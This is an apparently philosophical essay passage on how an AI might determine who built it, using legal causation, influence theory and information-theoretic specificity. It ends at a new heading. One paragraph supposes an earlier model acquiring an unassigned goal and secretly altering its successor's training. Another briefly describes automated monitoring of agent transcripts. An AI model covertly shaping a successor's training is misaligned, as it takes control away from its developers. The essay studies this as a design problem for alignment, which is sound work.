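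Redrawing a path doesn't change the order of events along it. If the farmer affects the AI only through the team, the team comes after the farmer in every model that includes both. But the order doesn't justify stopping at the engineers if someone else acts after them, and we can't use it to rank the engineers against the chip plant, which is on a different path.

American courts once used a rule that amounts to counting steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, describes the "first house rule". If sparks from a railroad burned down a town, the railroad had to pay only for the houses the sparks ignited directly, not for those that caught fire from a neighboring house. The result also depends on how one counts houses, since a row of ten homes under one roof could be one house or ten. The courts said they used the rule to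 protect a young industry from ruinous claims, a reason unrelated to causation.

### The last person to act

Dates, unlike step counts, stay the same when someone redraws the graph. The simplest time-based rule selects whoever acted last before the AI existed.

The running example leaves out the person who starts the final training run, so we add an operator, O, and require O = 1 for the AI to exist. The operator may be a technician who has never read the design and starts whatever run is next on the list. Under a last-actor rule, this technician is the AI's only builder. At a lab that schedules its runs automatically, the last person to act might be whoever booked the computers.

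The result also depends on which event the AI asks about. If it asks who caused this copy to run today, the last person to act could be a customer who opened a chat window.

The law had a last-actor rule too. If several attackers who were not working together mortally wounded the same victim one after another, only the last counted as the legal cause of the death. That rule at least restricts the choice to people who did something wrong. An AI's history contains no similar list of suspects, unless we already know who was trying to build it.

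A time limit would include more people than a last-actor rule. Under the common law of homicide, a person had legally caused a death only if the victim died within a year and a day of the act. A similar limit for an AI would exclude an engineer who designed the architecture two years before the launch but include a cleaner who worked in the building a month before it. Its length would also be arbitrary, as with any cutoff.

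### What courts add to the but-for test

Anglo-American courts usually divide causation into two questions. The first is whether the defendant's act was a cause in fact, which normally means a but-for cause. The second is whether it was also a proximate cause, one close enough to the harm, in the relevant sense, for the defendant to be liable.

Courts have had to adjust the but-for test for the same reasons as Halpern and Pearl. They impose liability, for example, where any two of three or more factors would have been enough, so a court would probably accept each engineer as a cause in fact. It would have to accept the ancestor too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada.

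Courts therefore have to rely mostly on proximate cause to narrow the set of causes, but the term has no agreed definition. Courts have required a proximate cause to be direct, foreseeable and not too remote, and to lead to the harm without freakish events in between. They often treat these requirements as synonyms, although their own decisions show that they are not.

The best-known case is *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (Cardozo, 1928), decided by New York's highest court. Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railroad platform when a man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to pull him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It was wrapped in newspaper, with no sign that it contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, which struck and injured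 Palsgraf.

The guards' push was a but-for cause of her injury, but the court rejected her claim by four votes to three. Cardozo, the chief judge, held that the guards had not been negligent toward her, regardless of what they owed the man with the package. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote, and nothing about a small parcel suggested a danger to someone standing far away. On this reasoning, the court didn't need to discuss proximate cause.

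Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so he had to explain where liability ends. He compared the effects of an act to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which alter the pond's history forever. He wrote that the law stops tracing these effects at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, and he called this "practical politics" rather than logic.

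Andrews did suggest that a court ask whether the act was a substantial factor in the result, whether the result followed naturally from it, how many other causes intervened, whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result, and how remote it was in time and space. He thought Palsgraf, who stood perhaps 25 or 30 feet from the explosion, was close enough that the court could not rule out proximate cause as a matter of law. But he gave no formula for combining these questions, and said the line would be "uncertain and wavering".

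A court can work with such a line because it only has to decide whether a particular defendant should pay, and it has the authority to do so. An AI looking for its builders has to apply the line to everyone in its past and, as with norms, it doesn't yet know whose convenience or sense of justice should count.

### Foreseeable risks

Many lawyers prefer a more definite test than Andrews's list. Under the foreseeable-risk test, also called the harm-within-the-risk test, a negligent person is liable only for the type of harm whose risk made the act negligent. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is negligent because the can might explode. If it instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death is outside that risk.

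Building an AI is not negligent in itself, so we adapt the test by asking whether the AI was the type of result a contributor could have foreseen. Like degrees of blame, this test excludes the farmer and any engineer who sincerely believed the code was for a spam filter. It keeps the lead, the other engineers, the investors and a chip plant that knew what its customer was making.

Legal liability also gives a reason to exclude strangers who could have stopped the project. People are usually not liable for failing to prevent something, unless their position, a promise or a danger they created gave them a duty to act. A stranger who never set fire to the data center had no duty to stop the AI from being created, even though the stranger's restraint is an actual cause of the AI's existence.

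But whether a result was foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Nobody could have foreseen that dropping a parcel wrapped in newspaper would injure a woman many feet away. Andrews argued that we should ask what one would expect once the parcel had exploded, and an injury at that distance was then easy to predict. Similarly, an engineer can foresee "a capable chatbot" without foreseeing an AI that searches its history for its makers and obeys them. If we describe the result more broadly, as "some useful program", everyone who wrote a free software library used in the project could have foreseen it too.

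The test doesn't match all legal decisions either. If someone lightly hits a man whose skull is unusually thin and the man dies, the attacker is liable for the death, although a light blow carries no foreseeable risk of killing. Conversely, suppose a man places a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, but the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. The bomber foresaw exactly this harm, yet under the usual doctrine he did not legally cause it, because the stranger's decision came in between.

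### When a free act breaks the chain

Decisions like the stranger's are central to Hart and Honoré's theory of causal selection. Among the conditions that were necessary for an effect, or necessary to a set that was sufficient for it, they count only free, informed and voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences as causes. The rest are background. If a second such act or coincidence comes between the first and the effect, it breaks the causal chain, and whatever came before it becomes background.

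This rule rightly excludes the farmer, because thousands of free choices came between the farmer and the AI, including each engineer's decision to take the job. It excludes the engineers' parents and schoolteachers for the same reason. The rule needs no time limit and doesn't count steps.

Taken literally, however, it also excludes most of the team. The investors paid, then the lead approved, then the engineers wrote the code, and then the operator freely started the training run. If each free act turns the earlier ones into background conditions, only the operator counts as a creator.

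The courts' conditions for an intervening act prevent this. The person who intervenes must act later than the defendant, make a significant difference, and be a responsible adult who is neither coerced nor unconscious. They must act independently of any motive the defendant supplied, and must usually intend the harm or be reckless about it. The stranger at the prison wall meets all of these conditions. The operator started the run on the lead's instructions, and the engineers worked on the lead's project for wages paid with the investors' money, so neither the operator nor the engineers break the chain that leads back to the lead and the investors. The conditions do exclude the chip plant if the lab had its own reasons for using the chips to build an AI.

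The table applies these rules to the running example, with the operator added:

| Contributor | Steps in the simple model | Last to act | Could foresee the AI | No independent free act intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | no | no |
| C | 1 | no | probably | no |
| L | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| I1, I2 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| E1 to E5 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| O | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

With the condition about motives, Hart and Honoré's rule keeps the lead and the engineers and excludes the ancestor, without a numerical cutoff. None of the scores in the earlier sections did that. But the rule also keeps the operator, whom nobody would call a builder of the AI, and anyone else who supplied a motive. Suppose a professor talked the lead into starting the project and did nothing more. The lead's approval wasn't independent of the professor's advice, so it doesn't break the chain, and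 the professor counts as a builder.

The rule can also exclude real builders. Suppose engineers design a model and write all its code, but then run out of money. A company that has never met them buys the code and trains the model for its own reasons. Because the purchase is a free, informed act with an independent motive, the rule treats the engineers' work as background, even though the design is theirs. A statute could settle such a case by defining the developer, but under Hart and Honoré's rule the answer depends on the history. It is also unclear how independent a motive must be, since people often take a job partly for the pay and partly because they already wanted to build an AI.

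### Whether causation itself fades

Moore rejects Andrews's view that people decide where to stop tracing causes. He holds that causation is a matter of degree and really does weaken as it passes through more events. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for someone to read an encyclopedia entry today, but so many other events have contributed since that his causal responsibility has "petered out".

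Moore argues partly from the purpose of the law. If punishment is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and compensation is meant to make people repair the damage they did, then courts need to know who really caused the harm, and they can't learn that from a label for the outcome of a policy debate. Several legal doctrines also seem to depend on causation having degrees. For example, courts sometimes divide damages among defendants partly by the strength of each one's causal connection to the harm.

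This view would be useful to an AI because, if the farmer's causal contribution really had faded to almost nothing, the AI could rule out the farmer as one of its creators on the facts, without deciding whose policy to follow.

A common objection is that distance alone doesn't seem to weaken a cause. Someone who mails poisoned candy across a continent kills the person who eats it just as someone who hands it over at the door does. A bomb that lies buried for years before it explodes has the same effect as one that explodes at once. Cardozo replied in an earlier case that the community strongly feels that distance matters. Moore, looking for a better answer, suggests in his encyclopedia entry that distance stands in for the number of events a cause has to pass through. Little happened to the mailed candy on its way, even though it traveled far.

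That answer brings back the problem of counting steps. Suppose each link in a chain passes on 90 percent of a cause's contribution. After 160 generations, the farmer's contribution would shrink to 0.9¹⁶⁰ of its original size, or about one part in 21 million. An engineer's contribution would shrink just as much if the code went through 160 edits, tests and merges before the final version. Moore could reply that nature has its own division into events, independent of anyone's model. An AI would then need to know what that division is, and it is hard to see why a generation of farmers should be one event when an afternoon of debugging is twenty.

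Contributions that fade along each line of descent also need not fade overall, because the number of lines doubles with each generation back. If each link preserves 90 percent of a contribution, and an ancestor's contributions along different lines add up, then the combined contribution of all an engineer's ancestors in one generation is 1.8 times that of the generation after it. Moore gives no such formula, and a steeper rate or a different way of combining the lines would avoid this result. But the claim that causation fades doesn't exclude the ancestors unless it specifies how fast.

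Even if we knew the right rate, a quantity that fades gradually has no natural cutoff. The jurist Jeremiah Smith proposed in 1911 that a cause should count if it was a "substantial factor". The encyclopedia entry compares choosing an exact cutoff on such a scale to finding the line between red and pink. A jury may be able to work with a vague standard, but an AI has to decide whether each person counts as one of its creators.

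Lawyers also have a maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. This fits awkwardly with the idea that causation itself fades with distance, since intending a result doesn't shorten the causal chain that leads to it. If a murderer's plan takes thirty years and a hundred steps to work, most people would still say the murderer killed the victim, so intention seems to matter more here than distance.

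### When the nearest contributor is an AI

In the examples so far, everyone near the end of the chain has been human, which is no longer realistic. Anthropic's amended *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, gives figures for its AI model Claude. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

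The 90 percent figure covers Anthropic's whole codebase, and much of a model's character comes from its training data and from decisions about what to train, so the figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work of making its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates more directly that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. An AI that used these grades to identify its makers would be relying on an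 earlier AI's opinion of its own role.

Outside evidence also suggests AI has a large role. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI accounted for much of the difference. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so anyone outside the company would have trouble reconstructing who did what.

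In the running example, suppose the five engineers now direct an earlier model to write the code instead of writing it themselves. Let W = 1 if the earlier model writes the code, which it does if at least three engineers direct it. In the equation for B, W = 1 replaces the requirement of three engineers. The earlier model is now one step from the new AI, and each engineer is two steps away. The earlier model also acts after the engineers have given their instructions, so it is closer to the new AI in time as well.

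### Tool or intervening agent

If the earlier model is a tool, its work belongs to the people who used it. A carpenter built the house even if a power saw made every cut, and the engineers built the AI even if they typed none of its code. The people who made the saw did not build the house, because the carpenter freely decided to use it. Likewise, the staff who made the earlier model don't count as builders of the new one unless they also worked on it.

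This answer is sensible when an engineer specifies a function and checks the result. It is less convincing when the model does most of a task from a broad request and people only supervise. Suppose a manager types "make the next version better at chemistry" and the model designs the experiments, runs them and chooses the training data. If the model is only a tool, then the manager did all of this, despite contributing little more than the operator who pressed start.

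Supervision may not add much to the human share. Anthropic also uses automated systems to monitor its agents for dangerous actions. IT之家 reports that these systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. This monitoring is for danger rather than design quality, so engineers may examine far more of the work in other ways. Still, the closest humans may not have seen what the model did.

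Suppose instead that the earlier model is an agent whose free, informed acts can break the causal chain. Everything people did before it acted then counts only as background. If the new AI looks for "the people who built you", it finds nobody. If it looks for "whoever built you", it finds the earlier model and takes a machine as its principal. It could trace its origins back through the generations to a model that humans wrote by hand, but it would then serve the staff of some early project, many of whom may have left years ago, instead of the people who commissioned it.

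The courts' conditions suggest a third answer, in which a model can be an agent without breaking the causal chain. To break the chain, an intervening actor must have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply. A model has no such motive if it writes code because its developers trained it to follow instructions and then told it to write code. It is in the position of an employee, and the engineers who directed it still count as creators. It may fail other conditions too, since very young children can't break a causal chain in law, and a model may not qualify as a responsible agent either.

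But the condition about motives also determines when a model would break the chain. The earlier model might acquire a goal nobody gave it and secretly alter its successor's training to serve that goal. Its act would come later than the engineers' instructions, make a large difference, and have an independent motive. If a model can be a responsible agent at all, this act breaks the chain, and the successor should regard the earlier model as its maker. Yet this is the case in which the designers would most want their AI to ignore the earlier model and listen to them.

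Designers might try to prevent this by fixing in advance how much autonomy turns a tool into an agent. The result would depend greatly on where they drew the line on Anthropic's scale of automation. If a model must be fully autonomous to count as an agent, agents did none of the measured work in August 2026. If it only has to lead the work, they did 26 percent, and if it only has to collaborate, they did over 90 percent. If leading is the threshold, agents did less than 1 percent of the work in February, so staff whose jobs stayed the same could have stopped being builders of a large part of the AI within six months.

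## Influence over what the AI is like

The legal rule about free acts counts the operator who started the training run as a creator, but it can exclude engineers whose design another company bought and trained. Most people would count the engineers and exclude the operator, presumably because the operator only decided whether the AI would exist, while the engineers decided what it would be like. Yudkowsky made this distinction when he said that the asteroid's miss explains the AI's existence but not its specific content. Philosophers of science have since found a way to measure the difference.

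### Switches and dials

The philosopher James Woodward illustrates the difference with a radio. The on-off switch and the tuning dial are both causes of what a listener hears, but the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while the dial determines which station plays. Woodward calls a cause specific to the extent that it gives fine-grained control over its effect, so the dial is more specific than the switch.

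Much of the interest in this idea comes from a dispute about genes. A cell needs many things to make a protein, including an enzyme that copies its DNA into RNA. Some theorists argue that genes have no special role among these causes, since the cell needs all of them. Their opponents reply that the enzyme works like the switch and the DNA like the dial, because changing the DNA sequence can change which protein the cell makes. The ancestor (A) and the project lead (L) pose the same problem, since the AI needed both and the equation for B doesn't distinguish them.

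All ten contributors in the running example are switches, since each affects only whether the AI exists. To find out who shaped the AI, we need a variable Y whose values are different kinds of AI, and variables for the choices people made about its design. Suppose one of the engineers picks the training objective from a list of eight, and each objective produces a different kind of AI.

### Lewis on influence

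David Lewis arrived at a similar idea while revising his theory of causation. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000), a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They would still have advanced if either officer had kept quiet, so neither order is a but-for cause. But the soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", they would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

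Lewis generalizes this using alterations. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a similar event in its place, that we describe so exactly that any difference in time or manner makes it a different alteration. C influences E if a substantial range of alterations of C, none too far from what happened, would have led to alterations of E that are not all the same. So how, when and whether E happens depends on how, when and whether C happens. C has more influence on E if C can vary in more ways and E varies more as a result, but Lewis gives no formula for combining the two into a degree of influence.

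Suppose a lead and a deputy both announce the same objective, and the team always follows the lead. By Lewis's test, the lead influenced the AI and the deputy did not. But the test does not exclude the engineers' Bronze Age ancestor, because almost everything that came earlier makes some difference to the AI's details, as with fragile events. Lewis thinks we may ignore slight differences, just as we call a box empty when it holds a little dust, but the ancestor's influence is not slight. If the ancestor had conceived a child on another day, a different child would have been born, and four thousand years later the engineers would have been different people.

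Influence can also miss someone who should count. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. Jones does what she wants, so she does nothing. If he had been about to do something else, she would have taken control of him. Changing Jones's initial brain state would not have changed his behavior, so the brain state doesn't influence the behavior, although it clearly caused it. *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) uses cases of this type against Lewis's theory.

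The same thing could happen in a lab. Suppose the board wants a particular objective and would overrule any engineer who picked another. The engineer independently picks the one the board wants, so the board never has to act. The engineer then had no influence over the objective, although most people would say the engineer chose it. Lewis's solution is to count a chain of influence as causation. Jones's brain state influences an intermediate state, which influences his behavior, so his brain state is a cause of his behavior. This would make the engineer a cause of the objective, but it would also make the ancestor a cause of what the AI is like, because a chain of births connects the ancestor to the AI.

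### Influence in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turn specificity into a number with the help of information theory. Their measure is the mutual information between a cause that we set by intervention and its effect (PreDCA also uses mutual information):

I(X̂; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ P(x̂) × P(y | x̂) × log₂ [P(y | x̂) / P(y)]

- X is a contributor's choice, and x is one of the options.
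- The hat means that we set X by intervention.
- P(x̂) is the probability that we set X to x.
- Y is the kind of AI that results, and y is one such kind.
- P(y | x̂) is the probability of y once we have set X to x.
- P(y) is the average of P(y | x̂) over all the options, each weighted by P(x̂).

The sums run over every option and every kind of AI. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The measure is the average drop in our uncertainty about the AI when we learn how somebody has set X.

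We set X by intervention. A journalist who always reports the objective correctly before the launch therefore scores 0, because changing the article would not change the AI.

If a radio has eight stations and every combination of switch and dial settings is equally likely, the switch has 1 bit of influence over what we hear and the dial has 1.5. With four stations, they tie at 1 bit. The dial's influence is surprisingly low because it has no effect when the radio is off, which is half the time. If we assume the radio is on, the eight-station dial has 3 bits and the switch has 0. For the same reason, an AI that wants to know who shaped it should take its own existence as given.

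The engineer picks each of the eight objectives with probability 1/8. Each leads with certainty to its own kind of AI, so P(y | x̂) is 1 for the matching kind and 0 for the others, and P(y) is 1/8 for every kind. The sum has eight nonzero terms:

8 × (1/8) × 1 × log₂ [1 / (1/8)] = log₂ 8 = 3 bits

If an investor's only choice is whether to pay, then given that the AI exists, the payment doesn't affect what kind of AI it is. P(y | x̂) therefore equals P(y), the logarithm is 0, and the investor has 0 bits of influence. The chip plant, the operator, and a lead who approves the project without any say in the design also have 0 bits. But an investor who will pay only for a coding assistant has some influence over content.

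Engineers who carry out somebody else's design exactly also have 0 bits, since they decide only whether to do the work. This is under-inclusive, because people say that a carpenter built a house even if an architect drew every detail. Few engineering jobs leave no decisions to the engineer, but some of the people credited in *Gemini 2.5* may have had jobs that came close.

The condition "given that the AI exists" also needs care. Suppose the engineers choose between an ambitious objective, which needs money from both investors, and a modest one, which needs money from only one. The first investor always pays, the second pays half the time, and the engineers choose each objective half the time. Among the cases in which an AI exists, the second investor's payment carries about 0.25 bits of information about the objective. Yet the engineers never take the payment into account. The second investor's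 refusals prevent some of the ambitious AIs from being built, so the AIs that do exist are more likely to be modest.

We can avoid this by varying only the design choices and leaving every contribution that the AI needed as it actually was. In *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) define a conditional measure in which we intervene first and condition afterwards, and they note that the reverse order requires counterfactuals. An AI looking for its makers needs the reverse order, because it already knows that it exists and wants to know how it might have been different.

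### The ancestor's three bits

Suppose the ancestor could have conceived a child on any of eight days, and each day would have led to a different child, different descendants and a different engineering team. Suppose also that each team would have built a different kind of AI. If we hold the rest of history fixed, the calculation is the same as for the engineer, and the ancestor has 3 bits of influence.

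But nobody could have used this influence to get one kind of AI rather than another. The third day leads to a coding assistant only if the rest of history goes exactly as it did. If one harvest fails or one couple never meets, the third day may lead to a chess program and the fifth to the coding assistant. So instead of holding the rest of history fixed, we can average over the ways it might have gone:

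P(y | x̂) = Σᵤ P(u) × P(y | x̂, u)

Here u is one way everything else could turn out, and P(u) is its probability. After four thousand years of other people's marriages, accidents and careers, all eight kinds of AI are about equally likely whichever day the ancestor chose. P(y | x̂) then almost equals P(y), so the ancestor's score falls to about 0.

The engineer's score remains high because the objective has nearly the same effect whatever the other circumstances, such as whether a colleague is ill that week or the chips arrive late. The table gives scores for a choice among eight equally likely options, each favoring a different kind of AI. When an option fails to produce the kind it favors, the other seven kinds are equally likely.

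| Chance that an option produces its own kind of AI | Influence in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.03 |
| 12.6% | 0.000007 |
| 12.5% (no effect) | 0 |

An engineer whose objective works as intended nine times out of ten still has 2.25 bits of influence. If the ancestor's choice of day raises the chance of one kind of AI from 12.5 to 12.6 percent, which is probably an overestimate, the ancestor has seven millionths of a bit.

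This measure comes closer to a principled filter than counting steps or changes. Adding a message between the lead and the AI makes the lead one step more distant, but the lead's score stays the same because the probability of each kind of AI given the lead's choice doesn't change. Adding more ancestors to the causal model doesn't lower the engineers' scores, though it lowered their Shapley values. The measure also doesn't need a time limit. Distant ancestors score low because so much was still undecided when they acted, but an old decision that reliably fixed some feature of the AI would still score high.

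The measure can also distinguish the lead from the ancestor, because it accounts for how reliably each person's choices carry through to the result, which the equation for B leaves out.

### Whose options and whose uncertainty

The figure of 3 bits depends on assuming that the engineer was equally likely to pick any objective. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is well defined only once we assign probabilities to its possible states, so an AI that uses their measure needs a source for those probabilities.

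Assuming equal probabilities would count some bystanders as creators. Suppose a stranger with a stolen password could have replaced the objective with any of the other seven, but left it alone. If we hold the engineer's choice fixed and treat the stranger's eight options as equally likely, the stranger also has 3 bits of influence. Realistic probabilities avoid this mistake. If the chance of each replacement was one in a thousand, the stranger has about 0.08 bits.

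But realistic probabilities also give determined builders low scores, because a person's score can't exceed the uncertainty in their own choice. An engineer who was 99.3 percent certain to pick the actual objective, with the rest of the probability spread evenly over the other seven, scores 0.08 bits, the same as the stranger. A founder who had always wanted to build exactly this AI, and would never have considered another, has no influence by this measure.

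Biologists face a version of this problem. In *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity*, the philosopher Marcel Weber argues that DNA and messenger RNA are the most specific causes of a protein's sequence if we consider only biologically possible alternatives, not those that are merely physically or logically possible. An AI could likewise consider only the options each person really had. That would probably exclude the stranger's stolen password, but it is harder to say whether an engineer was free to pick an objective that would have got them fired.

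The choice of probabilities can even make influence negative in a related measure used by Simoes and colleagues, which compares the uncertainty after an intervention with the uncertainty before anyone intervened. Suppose an engineer always picks a reliable objective that gives one particular kind of AI, but we imagine that the engineer picks it only half the time and otherwise picks an experimental one that gives any of eight other kinds at random. Griffiths and colleagues' measure gives the engineer 1 bit of influence. Simoes and colleagues' measure gives −1.5 bits, because the imagined choices make the outcome less certain than it was. The ordinary data processing inequality guarantees that information can't increase as it passes along a chain. Simoes and colleagues find that the causal version fails, so an AI that used their measure could not assume that influence only shrinks on its way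 from an ancestor to the engineers.

The probabilities of the background circumstances matter just as much, and an AI might not keep them constant. The ancestor's score is low because we don't know how the rest of history would have gone. A very capable AI might reconstruct much of that history, and as its uncertainty shrank, the ancestor's score would rise back toward 3 bits. To prevent this, the designers could specify the uncertainty that someone had at the time of the act, but they would still have to decide how well informed that person was.

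Averaging also counts influence that was never used. Suppose a colleague with an independent preference would have chosen the objective if the engineer had been ill, which had a 10 percent chance of happening. The engineer was well and made the choice. Lewis's method holds the engineer's health fixed, so the colleague has no influence. Averaging over illness gives the colleague about 0.04 bits. Lewis's method therefore excludes the colleague but keeps the ancestor, and averaging does the reverse. The AI could first apply Halpern and Pearl's definition, which excludes unused backups, and then measure the influence of the remaining causes.

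A more serious problem is that averaging can rule out people who plainly built the AI. Suppose one engineer picks the training data and another picks the training method, each from eight options. We number the options and the kinds of AI from 0 to 7, and the AI's kind is the sum of the two choices, minus 8 if the sum is more than 7. If every pair of choices is equally likely, knowing only one engineer's choice doesn't help us predict the AI's kind, so each engineer has 0 bits of influence. Together they have 3 bits, because we can work out the kind exactly from both choices.

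Each engineer is in the same position as the ancestor, because their choice determines the outcome if we know everything else but has no effect on average. If we score each engineer with the other's choice held fixed, each gets 3 bits, but by the same method so does the ancestor. Two colleagues can find out what the other has chosen, whereas the ancestor could not have found out what would happen over the next four thousand years. So we could hold fixed only what each person knew. That would distinguish the engineers from the ancestor, but the score would then depend on knowledge as well as influence, and two engineers in separate departments who never spoke would still get 0 bits each.

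### Which differences count

The score also depends on how we group AIs into kinds. If four of the eight objectives produce assistants and the other four produce game players, and we care only about that difference, the engineer scores 1 bit instead of 3. Merging kinds can lower a person's score but never raise it. It can also change who scores highest, as an example with two more contributors shows.

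Suppose that, besides the engineer who picks the objective, someone in marketing picks the AI's name from 1,024 candidates and a technician picks the random seed from about four billion. Each person is equally likely to pick any of their options. The name has no effect on the weights, and every combination of objective and seed gives different weights.

| What counts as a different AI | Objective | Name | Seed |
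|---|---|---|---|
| A different objective | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| A different objective or name | 3 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Different weights | 3 bits | 0 | 32 bits |

Mutual information measures how many alternatives a choice distinguishes, whether or not anyone cares about them. When the AI is described in the finest detail, a technician who typed a random number has, by this measure, more than ten times as much influence as the engineer who decided what the AI would try to do.

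Describing the AI in very fine detail may also raise the ancestor's score again. An AI trained on a large share of what people have written contains traces of who lived and what they did. If the ancestor had chosen another day, different people would have left those traces. Someone who could read the exact weights might be able to tell which day the ancestor chose, even without knowing how the rest of history went, and the ancestor's score could return to 3 bits. Averaging removes the ancestor only if the kinds of AI are defined broadly enough that these traces make no difference.

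Proportionality matches a cause's level of detail to that of an effect we have already described. It therefore doesn't help us choose the right grouping, because we first need to know which description of the AI to start from. Gebharter (2023), in *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, notes that many philosophers have called the idea ill-defined or problematic, but that causal models and information theory now make a precise definition possible. Even with a precise definition, we would still have to choose a description of the AI before applying it.

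The designers could tell the AI to count only differences in its goals. This is much less arbitrary than a cutoff date, since most people would agree that an AI's goals matter more than its name, and the designers wouldn't need to know who influenced what. But the choice of what to count still affects who qualifies. Counting abilities as well would favor the people who designed the architecture, and counting manner of speech would favor whoever wrote the instructions about tone. People who wrote text that the AI learns from may also score highly, even if they never heard of the project.

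### Looking for a gap

The scores are continuous, so once the options, the background and the kinds of AI are settled, the AI would still need a cutoff unless a wide gap separates the builders' scores from everyone else's.

Large teams make such a gap less likely. Suppose the five engineers choose between two objectives by majority vote, and each is equally likely to vote either way. The vote as a whole determines 1 bit, but each engineer has about 0.10 bits of influence. With 101 voters, each has about 0.005 bits. *Gemini 2.5* lists 3,295 authors, and with that many voters each would have about 0.00014 bits. A single outsider could easily have more influence than that, such as a teacher who gave an engineer a lasting preference for a certain method, or the author of a software library that makes some designs much easier than others.

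Influence scores may not separate the staff from other people who lived recently. Researchers whose published ideas the team adopted, managers who hired the engineers, and customers whose complaints changed the next version could all have scores that overlap with those of the staff. There may still be a wide gap between all these people and the Bronze Age ancestors, whose influence passes through many more accidents.

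Experiments could provide some of the evidence. A lab can change one design decision, retrain a small model, and test whether its goals or behavior change. Repeating this for many decisions, under varied conditions, would show which ones reliably shape the model, and the lab might be able to learn from its records who made them. These findings might not hold for a model thousands of times larger. No similar experiment is possible for a teacher or an ancestor, so their scores would have to come from a model of how history might have gone. Griffiths and colleagues demonstrated their measure on a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, which has far fewer causes than an AI project.

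A gap in one set of scores would not be enough, because the designers could have produced it by their choice of probabilities or kinds of AI. The gap would have to appear under many reasonable choices, with the same people above it each time. If redefining a kind of AI moved the gap from one group of engineers to another, the designers would be choosing the builders by choosing the definition.

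## Intention to make the AI and officially assigned roles

The technician who typed the random seed had 32 bits of influence over the AI's exact weights, but didn't care which weights resulted. The engineer who picked the training objective chose it to get a particular kind of AI. Many philosophers think the maker of a thing differs from its other causes because the maker's work is guided by an idea of what to make.

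### How artifacts depend on their makers

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact* (1999), the philosopher Risto Hilpinen describes an artifact as an object intentionally made for a purpose. Under his Dependence Condition, the existence of an artifact and some of its properties depend on an author's intention to make an object of a certain kind. The author's work on the object connects the intention to the result. A tailor who makes a coat also produces scraps of cloth, but intends to make only the coat.

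In *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, Juvshik gives a stricter version that largely follows the philosopher Amie Thomasson. Something is a chair, for example, only if it is the successful product of somebody's intention to make a chair.

Requiring an intention to make the AI excludes the Bronze Age ancestor, a farmer who had no idea of an AI and so couldn't have acted in order to make one. We don't have to count causal steps, set a time limit or estimate how else history might have gone. The requirement excludes the bus driver and the engineers' parents for the same reason. The chip plant intended to make chips, so it is the maker of the chips but not of the AI.

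The condition is harder to apply to a team. Juvshik notes that the usual picture of a lone artisan doesn't fit a skyscraper or the Large Hadron Collider. Juvshik distinguishes three people we might call the maker: the designer, the assembler, and whoever ensures that the assembly follows the design, and treats the designer's intentions as central. In the running example, the engineers design and assemble the AI, and a project lead who checks their work against a plan is a maker in the third sense.

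Authorship also has degrees. Hilpinen cites St. Bonaventure, who in the 13th century distinguished four ways of making a book. A scribe copies other people's words, a compiler combines them, a commentator adds explanations to them, and an author writes mainly his own. Someone who copies an AI's weights is like the scribe, and someone who retrains another company's model is like the commentator or the author, depending on how much of the result is new. Bonaventure gave no exact cutoff, so an AI that had to choose between the original team and the retrainers would still need one.

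A plan can also fail, as when a team wants a chess program and ends up with a general assistant. Under the stricter condition, nobody made the assistant, because nobody intended one. Juvshik thinks a community can sometimes settle what kind of thing an object is. For example, a device designed for descending a rope became one for protecting a partner because climbers used it that way. Juvshik's intuition is that the person who made the failed attempt is still the maker, even when a community settles what the object is. This would keep the chess team as the assistant's makers, but it doesn't settle how far the result can stray from the plan.

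### A formal test for intention

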